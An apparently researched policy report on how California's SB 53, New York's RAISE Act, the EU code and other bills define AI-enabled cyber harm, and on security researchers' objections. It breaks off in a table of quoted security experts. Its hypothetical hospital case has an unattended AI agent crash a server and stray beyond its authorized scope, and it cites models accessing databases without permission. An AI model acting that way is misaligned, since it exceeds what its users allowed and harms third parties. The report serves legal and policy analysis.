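# Security community objections to cyber provisions in frontier AI laws

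## Security work, dual-use AI and the laws in dispute

Frontier AI laws place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. These laws include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each has developers plan for a short list of very large harms, including cyberattacks that a model carries out or enables. Some computer security professionals object to that item, the cyber trigger. Much of their defensive work looks like attacking, and they expect developers that must plan for cyberattacks to make their models less likely to help with that work.

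The laws put no duty on a researcher who merely uses a model, so any effect they have on security research comes through developers' choices. Trade associations and advocates of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls) have also used security arguments against these laws, but their objections are not evidence of what working defenders think.

### Why a defender's request can look like an attacker's

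Vulnerability researchers search software and systems for flaws that an attacker could use. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. After a break-in, incident responders work out how the intruder entered, what they took or changed, and how to block that route.

Suppose a programmer gives a model forty lines from a program that stores customers' names. The program reserves space for 64 characters and copies in each name without checking its length. The programmer asks the model to find the flaw, demonstrate it and fix it. A useful answer identifies the missing check, supplies an input that overruns the space and crashes the program, such as a 300-character name, and adds a line that rejects names that are too long.

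A short script that sends the 300-character name would be a simple proof of concept, code that shows a flaw can be exploited. Defenders want one to confirm that the flaw is real and to help decide which flaws to repair first. An attacker who has found the same program on someone else's server could ask for the script in exactly the same words and use it to attack that server. Attackers can also learn from the repair where to look on machines whose owners have not yet installed it.

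Help of this kind is dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. Often the only difference between the two is authorization, the system owner's permission for access or testing within a stated scope. The code does not show whether that permission exists. A penetration tester can tell the model about a contract with a bank, but an attacker can falsely claim to have one.

In draft guidance of January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) conceded that beneficial and malicious uses of a model to write software or probe systems "may not be easily distinguished" without more context. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by disclose.io, quotes the passage. The group has spent years asking organisations to publish policies for receiving vulnerability reports.

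Developers respond with safeguards (training, filters and account controls) that limit what a model will do. Strict safeguards produce false refusals, in which the model turns down a legitimate request, but loose ones help attackers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. Developers were refusing offensive cyber requests before any legislature drafted these bills, as disclose.io acknowledges, so a refusal today is not by itself evidence that the law caused it.

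### What the laws require of developers

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how these parts fit together.

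Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

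A large developer's central duty is to publish a written safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, how it reviews them before deployment, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

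Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), the state's Attorney General enforces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

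SB 53 lets companies choose their own mitigations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this arrangement "trust but verify": developers hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The statute therefore does not list cyber requests that a model must refuse. A developer could in principle rely on monitoring, approval of known users, or refusals, provided it publishes its approach and follows it.

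New York uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue but is stricter on timing and enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must register with the state. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the grounds include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A company whose framework commits it to blocking some class of cyber requests therefore takes a legal risk if it quietly stops blocking them. The Act also exempts qualifying academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities from developers' duties, but this exemption does not help independent researchers who use someone else's model.

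Europe's AI Act is binding, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. An explainer on the code's safety chapter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET (2025)) describes the safety duties. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Those who sign the code must always assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

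A signatory to the European code sets its own limit on acceptable risk, but it must do so beforehand and is supposed to release a model only when every risk is within that limit. This ties cyber risk to the release decision more tightly than SB 53 does. The Californian law requires a developer's framework to describe a review of mitigations before deployment, but it sets no standard for the outcome. However, the public gets less information in Europe because the code requires published summaries only under limited conditions, which CSET criticises.

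None of these instruments bases coverage on a model's skill at hacking. Under SB 53, a developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has no obligations, however good the models are at breaking into networks, and a large developer above that threshold must produce a framework even if its model cannot exploit a single flaw. The framework must manage "catastrophic risk", which covers cyberattacks only where the harm would pass a high threshold of casualties or damage. A security firm does not become a developer by buying access to a model, though the National Law Review advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify models to examine the question more closely.

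### From the veto of SB 1047 to December 2026

The laws took their present form in about eighteen months, and the main American ones grew out of a bill that failed.

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which the legislature had passed. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as a stricter version of what followed. According to WilmerHale, the later law left out mandatory third-party audits, testing and certification before launch, and a required means of shutting down deployed models.
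- 10 July 2025: the European Commission received and published the final code. Thirteen independent experts had written it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which the state's legislature had passed in June. She had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and legislators then bargained some stronger provisions back in, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts.
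- 27 March 2026: Hochul signed the agreed amendment, which repealed the article as first passed and put a new one in its place. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version brought some key definitions into line with California's.

The date of an objection matters because it shows which text the critic was responding to. Critics of SB 1047 objected to a bill with audits and shutdown requirements, and critics of the RAISE Act in the summer of 2025 had read a different text from the one New York will enforce.

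Of the two American laws in this timeline, only SB 53 is in force as of December 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and California is already building on it. In September, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors and an executive order that convened experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). On 18 November, the state released recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

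The European code remains voluntary, but the duties behind it are now enforceable. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The Commission allowed a second year for models already on the market, so enforcement against those begins in August 2027.

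Other states have followed California. Connecticut's provisions for frontier developers took effect on 1 October 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, which adds independent audits, takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act. No federal statute overrides any of them. The leading proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants to preserve state laws that are more protective. The bill as introduced has no provision for security research, according to disclose.io.

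### What protects researchers in the United States

A researcher's own legal exposure comes from older federal statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what the authorization allows. A penetration tester who stays within the scope of a signed agreement can show that the work was authorized. Someone who probes a company's website uninvited, finds a security flaw and reports it may have no such defense, even if the company is grateful.

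Under the Justice Department's charging policy for such cases, prosecutors "should decline prosecution" if the conduct was good-faith security research, meaning testing to find and fix flaws in a way meant to avoid harm. But as disclose.io points out, the policy gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. It also guides only federal prosecutors, so a state prosecutor can still bring charges under state law and a company can still sue.

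Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from getting around the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who breaks a lock to study the code inside a device can therefore violate the Act without stealing anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, may adopt temporary exemptions, and one of the current ones covers good-faith security research. It lifts only the ban on breaking the lock, and the regulation expressly excludes protection from liability under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

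That exemption is now up for renewal and will probably be renewed. On 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office gave notice that the Register intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which drew meaningful opposition and must go through the full procedure. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Librarian has not yet issued the final rule.

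In the previous round of rulemaking, in October 2024, the Copyright Office refused a similar exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The petitioners wanted to let researchers bypass digital protections to test models for bias and discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* (2024) reports that the Register attributed the obstacles supporters described to third parties' control of online platforms, not to copyright law. The same reasoning would apply to a defender whose request a hosted model refuses, because the obstacle is the provider's safeguards and terms of use. Neither the charging policy nor the existing copyright exemption obliges a provider to answer.

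## How each law defines cyber harm and what it leaves out

A security test falls within one of these laws' definitions of cyber harm if it involves the kind of conduct described and the harm is large enough. The American texts set the harm threshold so high that no ordinary test would reach it. They differ more in the conduct they cover, and only Connecticut's makes the system owner's permission part of the definition of a cyberattack.

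### The operative words

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024), in its final text, defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from "a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting, a cyberattack" on critical infrastructure. Harm on that scale would have counted even if the model had only given someone precise instructions for attacking a power grid and that person had carried out the attack. A separate clause covered equally large harm from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also included other grave harms "of comparable severity".

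Early critics of the bill were responding to different wording. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, relied on the term "hazardous capability". A model had this capability if someone could use the model to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the damage would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The final text instead covered harm that a model caused or materially enabled. Newsom vetoed that text on 29 September 2024, according to the bill history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

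SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the last case, its conduct must be "either a cyberattack" or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

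The law covers expert-level help with weapons, but its cyber clause applies only when the model carries out the attack itself, with no meaningful human involvement. The clause therefore excludes a model that coaches a human intruder through every step, whatever the damage. The law's opening findings use the broader-sounding phrase "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", but they do not change the definition.

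The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covers hacking only as a crime and never uses the word "cyberattack". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applies to a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and whose conduct would, "if committed by a human, constitute a crime specified in the penal law". The crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and the harm must be death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Hacking offences generally depend on a lack of permission, so an authorized test would ordinarily fall outside the act. New Jersey's pending A 5275 also relies on autonomous criminal conduct and never names cyberattacks, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Its threshold is 25 deaths.

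New York added the word "cyberattack" when it amended the RAISE Act, in a compromise that adopted much of California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's cyber clause word for word and lowers the Act's casualty threshold to more than 50. Under the new wording, a cyberattack counts whether or not it is a crime. This is worse for security testers, because the link to criminal law had excluded authorized work.

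SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act all leave "cyberattack" undefined. Security professionals describe a penetration test as an attack with permission, so the term could be read to cover authorized testing. A testing firm's lawyer could argue that the legislature must have meant hostile acts, because California's clause lists the word beside murder, assault, extortion and theft. The other side could respond that the condition that the conduct would be a crime applies only to the second half of the clause, not to "cyberattack". The lawyer's reading seems better, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

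### Vulnerability discovery and defensive use in the European code

The European code describes cyber harm most broadly. The cyber offence entry in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* covers risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". Because enabling an attack is enough, the entry covers a model that helps a human attacker. It also includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact of offensive operations. Its examples of the latter are "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling".

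The code names automated vulnerability discovery as a means of attack, but a model's ability to find flaws does not by itself make it an unacceptable risk. A developer that follows the code has to measure how well its model finds and exploits flaws, an ability that is equally useful to defenders. The code also lists "offensive cyber capabilities" as a source of risk but has no matching entry for defensive ones. Its closest provision is an instruction to consider the balance between offence and defence.

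The code contains no exception for defensive use. Several provisions come close.

- One of its recitals, the introductory principles that guide interpretation, encourages "targeted methods that specifically address risks while maintaining beneficial capabilities". The example it gives is biomedical research. The same reasoning would suit security work, and a developer could cite it, but the recital does not commit anyone to keeping defenders' access open.
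- The list of possible safety measures includes limiting access to "vetted users" and training the model to refuse certain requests. A developer can therefore comply by approving known defenders, or by refusing everyone. The same list mentions offering tools that help others mitigate the model's risks, which could cover a defensive product.
- Developers must give independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions, and must not retaliate against those who follow stated rules. This protects people who test the model. Someone who uses the model to test a bank's network gets nothing from it.

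A developer that signs the code must also give the EU's AI Office a report listing the topics on which its model is meant to refuse instructions, but it need not make that list public. California requires the public transparency report for each new frontier model to state any "generally applicable restrictions" on its use, so a tester there can at least look up the general rules.

### Five limits on the provisions

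The harm threshold protects testers the most. A badly run test might cost a client millions of dollars, while California's and New York's laws cover only financial losses above a billion. The amendments to SB 53 also excluded losses in the value of equity, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so a fall in a company's share price after an attack does not count toward the threshold.

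The threshold protects security testers less than it appears to, because it applies to a risk that the developer must foresee. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess whether its model as a whole "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A model that can find the flaws in one hospital's software for a tester may be able to find the same flaws in a thousand hospitals for a criminal. Any restriction the developer then adopts may also affect the tester, even though the tester's own work could never cause a billion dollars of damage.

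SB 53 also leaves unclear which damage can be added together. SB 1047 counted "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", but SB 53 requires a "single incident" without defining the term. Suppose a model breaks into 1,000 companies through one shared flaw and costs each of them $2 million. The total is $2 billion, twice SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but if each break-in is a separate incident, none of them reaches it.

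Only SB 1047 limited its cyber clause to critical infrastructure, which it defined as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. An attack on a chain of clothes shops would have fallen outside the clause. But the limit would have done little for people who test hospitals, water systems and power companies, where defenders have good reason to look for flaws before an attacker does. The bill's clause on autonomous crimes also applied to any target, so it could have covered attacks that the cyber clause excluded. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act dropped the limit, and the European code mentions critical systems only as an example.

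SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act cover cyber harm only when there is no meaningful human involvement. This excludes most present-day security work. A researcher who asks a model to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept and suggest a repair is directing the work, so the clause does not apply. It also does not apply to an attacker who works in the same way.

The Californian clause covers only conduct that has no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. disclose.io points out that an AI scanner on an authorized job may have no such oversight "in the moment", so autonomy does not separate testing from attack. That reading assumes the oversight has to happen while the agent is running, but the clause does not say when oversight, intervention or supervision must take place. A firm could argue that it supervised the agent by fixing the list of targets, capping the rate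 of requests and keeping an engineer on call to stop the run. The engineer on call is probably the strongest of these, because someone could then have intervened. A list of targets written a week earlier is harder to call supervision.

The exclusion for public information seems to protect much security work, since researchers publish so much of what they know. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", and the amended RAISE Act copies this. The exclusion would cover a model that explains a documented flaw or reproduces an exploit anyone can download. The New York text of 2025 had no such exclusion, and neither does the European code.

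The exclusion for publicly available information is hard to apply to new flaws. Software security textbooks explain how to attack a program by sending a 300-character name to a field with room for 64, but nobody has published a script that does this to a particular private program. It is unclear whether the textbook is "substantially similar" to that script. SB 53 also requires a public source "other than a foundation model", so the exclusion does not apply if the only other place to get the answer is a freely downloadable AI model. SB 1047 was looser, because a smaller model that the bill did not cover could count as another source.

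Another reason this exclusion does little for testers under SB 53 is that it covers information a model outputs, while the cyber clause covers conduct a model carries out without supervision. The clause therefore never covered a model's explanation of a flaw. The exclusion mattered more in SB 1047, where a model's "precise instructions" could count toward cyber harm.

The last limit concerns how much the model contributed to the harm. SB 1047 required that the model cause or "materially enable" the harm, and SB 53 requires that the developer's activities with the model "materially contribute" to it. Both texts add that when a model is combined with other software, the resulting harm counts only if the model's own part was material. A server crash caused by a conventional scanning program would therefore not count if the model only wrote up the findings. The model's part would plainly be material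 if it chose the target, adjusted the scanner and decided to try again after the first failure, so this limit excludes less harm as models become more useful to testers.

New York's 2025 text also had a rule for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". The developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. The third condition gave developers a reason to adopt stricter safeguards, since a company that had already taken every reasonable precaution could argue that nothing more would have helped. The rule would have mattered less for hacking than for weapons, because the clause that could cover hacking already applied only when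 no human intervened. The amended definition omits the rule.

### Assistance in Michigan and Illinois, permission in Connecticut

Michigan's HB 4668 describes the risk as "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and Illinois's HB 3506 uses the same wording. disclose.io, which compared the bills, considers this the worse of the two main approaches to drafting. It clearly covers more conduct than the other approach, because it includes any assistance from a model, even when a human tester supervises every step. Only the threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, keeps out ordinary security work.

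A legislator who worries mainly about people misusing models would want the word "assisted". A criminal who steers a model by hand can do as much damage as an unsupervised agent, and SB 53's cyber clause doesn't cover that criminal. But the word describes legitimate help equally well. Michigan's bill excludes making a model available for "evaluating the foundation model" from its definition of deployment. That exclusion covers tests of the model but not tests that use the model on someone else's system.

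Neither bill had become law by 24 August 2026. Michigan's was in the House Communications and Technology Committee, which got it back on 19 March after a motion to advance it. The Illinois bill, HB 3506, had been in the House Rules Committee since April 2025 and gained a co-sponsor in January 2026. Illinois did enact SB 315, which uses California's formula on human oversight, so HB 3506 seems unlikely to become a second law on the subject.

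Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, already in force, starts from California's formula but adds a definition of "cyberattack", which California leaves undefined. A cyberattack must involve gaining access to computers or networks "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and that access must harm the integrity or availability of data or a system. An authorized test is therefore not a cyberattack, even if no one supervised it. disclose.io recommends this definition to other drafters, along with other proposals for new wording.

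Connecticut's definition fits the way testers already work. Before a test begins, the testing firm and its client sign a document that names the systems, dates and methods. The definition gives that document legal weight in deciding what the developer has to plan for.

Authorization under the definition may not cover everything a test touches. A hospital may authorize a test of its whole network although an outside company owns some of the machines, and the hospital cannot give permission on that company's behalf. An agent that follows a connection from a permitted server to a forbidden one has exceeded its authorization, even if the tester never intended it. The definition also requires impaired integrity or availability, so an intruder who copies patient records and changes nothing appears to fall outside it, although the separate reference to theft might cover the conduct. A developer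 that receives a request for exploit code cannot tell whether the person asking has a signed scope. The definition removes authorized tests from the risk the developer must manage, but the developer can still refuse them. Preventing such refusals would take a safe harbour, a rule protecting stated conduct from restriction, and none of the state measures that disclose.io examined has one for this work.

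### A hospital test that goes wrong

Suppose a security firm has a hospital's signed permission to test a named group of servers. One evening an employee starts an AI agent, built on a frontier model that all these laws cover, and leaves it running unattended overnight. The agent crashes the patient records server while testing a flaw in it. Staff work on paper until the next afternoon, and the outage costs $2 million. Nobody is hurt, and the agent accesses only the servers it was permitted to test.

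SB 1047's cyber clause might have covered the conduct, because the model acted on a hospital's systems and the clause applied with or without human supervision. But the bill did not define "cyberattack", and it limited critical infrastructure to systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect in the state. Losing one hospital's records server may not have that effect. The clause on autonomous crimes probably would not apply, because the hospital had agreed to the test. Under either clause, the $2 million in harm falls far short of the $500 million required.

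Whether the conduct qualifies is harder to decide under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Nobody was watching the agent or ready to stop it, so the firm would struggle to show meaningful supervision. Its better argument is that an authorized test is not a cyberattack, but neither statute settles that question. The outage cost 0.2% of the $1 billion damage threshold in both laws. New York's 2025 text has the same threshold but probably doesn't cover the conduct, because a test with the owner's consent is not ordinarily a crime.

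In Michigan and under Illinois's HB 3506, whether the conduct qualifies also depends on what "cyberattack" means. The answer would be the same if the employee had stayed at the keyboard all night. In Connecticut, the conduct does not fit the definition because the agent stayed within the permission the hospital gave.

The European code sets no threshold in money or casualties. If an AI agent found and exploited a flaw unaided and caused an outage at one hospital, the outage would not be a "large-scale" attack, so it would not be the risk the code describes. However, the code requires developers to assess the agent's ability to find and exploit such flaws before release.

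| Text and status | Does the conduct fit the definition? | Does a $2 million outage reach the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text: vetoed 29 September 2024 | Arguable: no definition of "cyberattack", and one hospital may not be critical infrastructure | No: at least $500 million or mass casualties |
| SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026 | Arguable: nobody supervised the agent, but "cyberattack" has no definition | No: more than $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
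| RAISE Act, 2025 text: replaced in March 2026 | Probably not: the owner's consent ordinarily means there is no crime | No: at least $1 billion, or at least 100 people |
| RAISE Act, amended: takes effect 1 January 2027 | Arguable, as under SB 53 | No: same figures as SB 53 |
| EU code: voluntary, with binding duties behind it | No as a single event, but the agent's skill is one the developer must assess | No figure, but one hospital is not "large-scale" |
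| Michigan HB 4668: in a House committee on 24 August 2026 | Arguable, with or without supervision | No: more than $1 billion, or more than 100 people |
| Illinois HB 3506: in the House Rules Committee on 24 August 2026 | Arguable, with or without supervision | No: same figures as Michigan |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15: in force since 1 October 2026 | No, because the agent stayed within scope | No: same figures as SB 53 |

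The agent's conduct is more likely to count as a cyberattack if it goes beyond what it was authorized to test. Suppose it follows a connection from the records server to a laboratory company's machine, which it had no permission to test, and crashes that machine instead. This meets Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack because the agent exceeded the access the hospital had granted and made a system unavailable. In California and New York, it also becomes much harder to argue that the incident was an authorized test and therefore not a cyberattack. The damage is still $2 million, so the incident is no closer to meeting any American threshold.

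Reporting rules can apply below those thresholds. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require developers to report a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. If the agent had left its agreed scope and the outage had injured one patient, the developer might have to report it. Loss of control would be difficult to show, though, and neither statute defines it. If an agent crashes a fragile server while doing what its user asked, it is not clear that anyone has lost control of it.

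SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text would have required reports of some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone. Both covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that accessed another company's machine unprompted could have met that description even if it injured no one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the amendments to SB 53 limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

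The original outage, in which no one was injured and the agent did not stray, is most likely to lead to a report in Europe. Developers who sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to property within 15 days. The European Commission's text sets no monetary threshold for either. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days, but only if it is "serious and irreversible", and the hospital had its records back by the afternoon. A developer could reasonably decide that a $2 million outage was serious harm to property. It would then have to give the AI Office an analysis of the cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. For this test, those inputs would include the security firm's instructions to its agent.

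## What security practitioners and companies told lawmakers

A penetration tester who read the drafts of these laws could have found most of their gaps in time for lawmakers to fix them. Companies, investors and open-source groups wrote to the drafters at length, but very little of what they wrote concerned defenders who use AI models, and almost none of it came from those defenders.

### Liability, open models and SB 1047

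For its hearing on SB 1047 on 18 June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 39 supporters, 19 opponents and four organisations whose position depended on amendments. Most of the opponents were business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the California Land Title Association. No association of penetration testers or vulnerability researchers appears on either side, and neither do the security companies HackerOne, Rapid7 and Trail of Bits or the Cybersecurity Coalition, a trade group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, would support the bill if it were amended, but the list does not include its reasons.

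Most of the opposition concerned liability, especially for companies that release open-weight models. Early drafts required a developer to be able to shut down its model and every copy derived from it, but a company that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Databricks, all of which release open models, made this point in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, organisations and individuals predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) compared the developer of an open model to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will type a ransom note on it. Meta, Google and more than 130 startup founders also wrote, mainly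 about innovation and vague drafting, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

The open-source groups did make security arguments, but these were about finding flaws in the models themselves. The AI Alliance argued that outsiders who can inspect a model's parameters find its weaknesses sooner, which helps the makers of open and closed models alike. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face likewise wrote that researchers can test open models more easily. Open models also help testers who are looking for flaws in other systems, such as a hospital's server. These testers need a model that will answer their questions, and with an open model no provider can block the answer. A law that kept the next generation of models closed would therefore leave defenders more dependent on what the providers of hosted models allow. This would have been a good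 argument for the open-source groups, but none of them made it.

The word "chill" appears often in these letters and is easy to misread. The AI Alliance warned that the bill would "chill innovation in the field of AI". R Street's coalition predicted a "chilling effect on AI research and development", and mentioned research into how models work and how to make them safe. Neither statement described a model refusing a security researcher's request. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a list of opponents from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, reprints both statements, so readers may mistake them for additional objections.

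Opponents got some of what they wanted. In June the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. It also abolished the "limited duty exemption", which would have spared developers most duties if they could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce had called this a "perpetual catch-22", since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The AI Alliance had wanted an exemption that open-source developers could use. Without any exemption, every developer of a covered model would have had to assess the model's risks.

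Mozilla and its co-signatories complained in August that the bill did not say clearly what "reasonable assurance" of safety meant. Later that month, legislators changed the standard to "reasonable care", according to SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, attributed the August changes partly to requests from Anthropic.

One of the June deletions mattered to security researchers, although nobody seems to have requested it on their behalf. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in April that a model could have a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after outside experts modified it. The text before the June hearing specified experts "intending to demonstrate those abilities". If a researcher had trained an open model further on exploit code to show that it could then break into a power company,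 the demonstration would have counted against the model's developer, giving the developer a good reason to discourage such research. The AI Alliance objected to the clause for a different reason, that further training "could introduce almost anything to the model". The committee deleted the clause while rewriting the whole definition, a change it presented as simplification.

### Theft of models and the cyber trigger

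SB 1047 also required developers to protect their models against theft and tampering, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded intruders who pursue a target over a long period. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, listed these protections among the duties that startups would struggle to afford. The firm added that "bad actors" could use public records requests to obtain the sensitive reports the bill required.

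A more technical objection to this duty is that no defence keeps out a patient state-backed intruder for ever, so a developer might pay penalties for a theft nobody could have prevented. This seems to be a misreading of the bill, which required protections "appropriate in light of the risks" but did not require them to succeed. In any case, a rule about guarding a model's parameters does not directly affect whether the model will help a tester write a proof of concept.

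Objections to the cyber trigger itself were much rarer, and the clearest came from business lobbyists. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, an August 2024 notice urging legislators to vote no, a coalition of trade associations complained that the bill defined critical harm so broadly that it included "automated phishing campaigns". The definition covered only campaigns that caused at least $500 million in damage. A campaign that stole $2,000 from each of 1,000 people would cause $2 million in losses.

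The coalition also warned that the bill would stop businesses from developing "the very AI technologies that could protect against dangerous models developed elsewhere". This comes closer to the defenders' objection than anything else the opponents of SB 1047 wrote. But the coalition spoke for companies that build AI products, and it did not mention researchers who use them, refusals, or authorization.

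Andreessen Horowitz argued that a state law on large-scale cyberattacks would add little because they are already a federal crime, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But SB 1047 overlapped with that act less than the firm suggested, because the act punishes attackers, usually after an attack, while SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions beforehand.

Legislators rewrote the trigger, but for reasons unrelated to security testing. Until June, a harm counted only if it would have been much harder to cause without the model. The committee worried that this would exclude stabbings by a robot, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. It replaced the condition with an exclusion for information that was already public.

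The new wording was probably a step backwards for security work. Under the old wording, if any competent tester could exploit an unpublished flaw by hand in an afternoon, a developer could have argued that its model made little difference to an attack through that flaw. The new wording removed that argument, and the exclusion did not cover unpublished flaws. Legislators later narrowed the clause again, but none of the objections described here had asked for the final wording.

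### Security professionals in the trade press

Some people from security companies did comment on SB 1047, but to reporters. SC Media quoted one on the amendments in August 2024. Its article *Cybersecurity experts praise veto of California's AI safety bill*, published after Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September, quoted seven people from security and data companies.

| Speaker | Employer's business | Main point |
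|---|---|---|
| Dane Grace, Brinqa (August) | Managing security risks | The bill was "theater" that penalised small companies, and nobody knew who would judge "reasonable care" |
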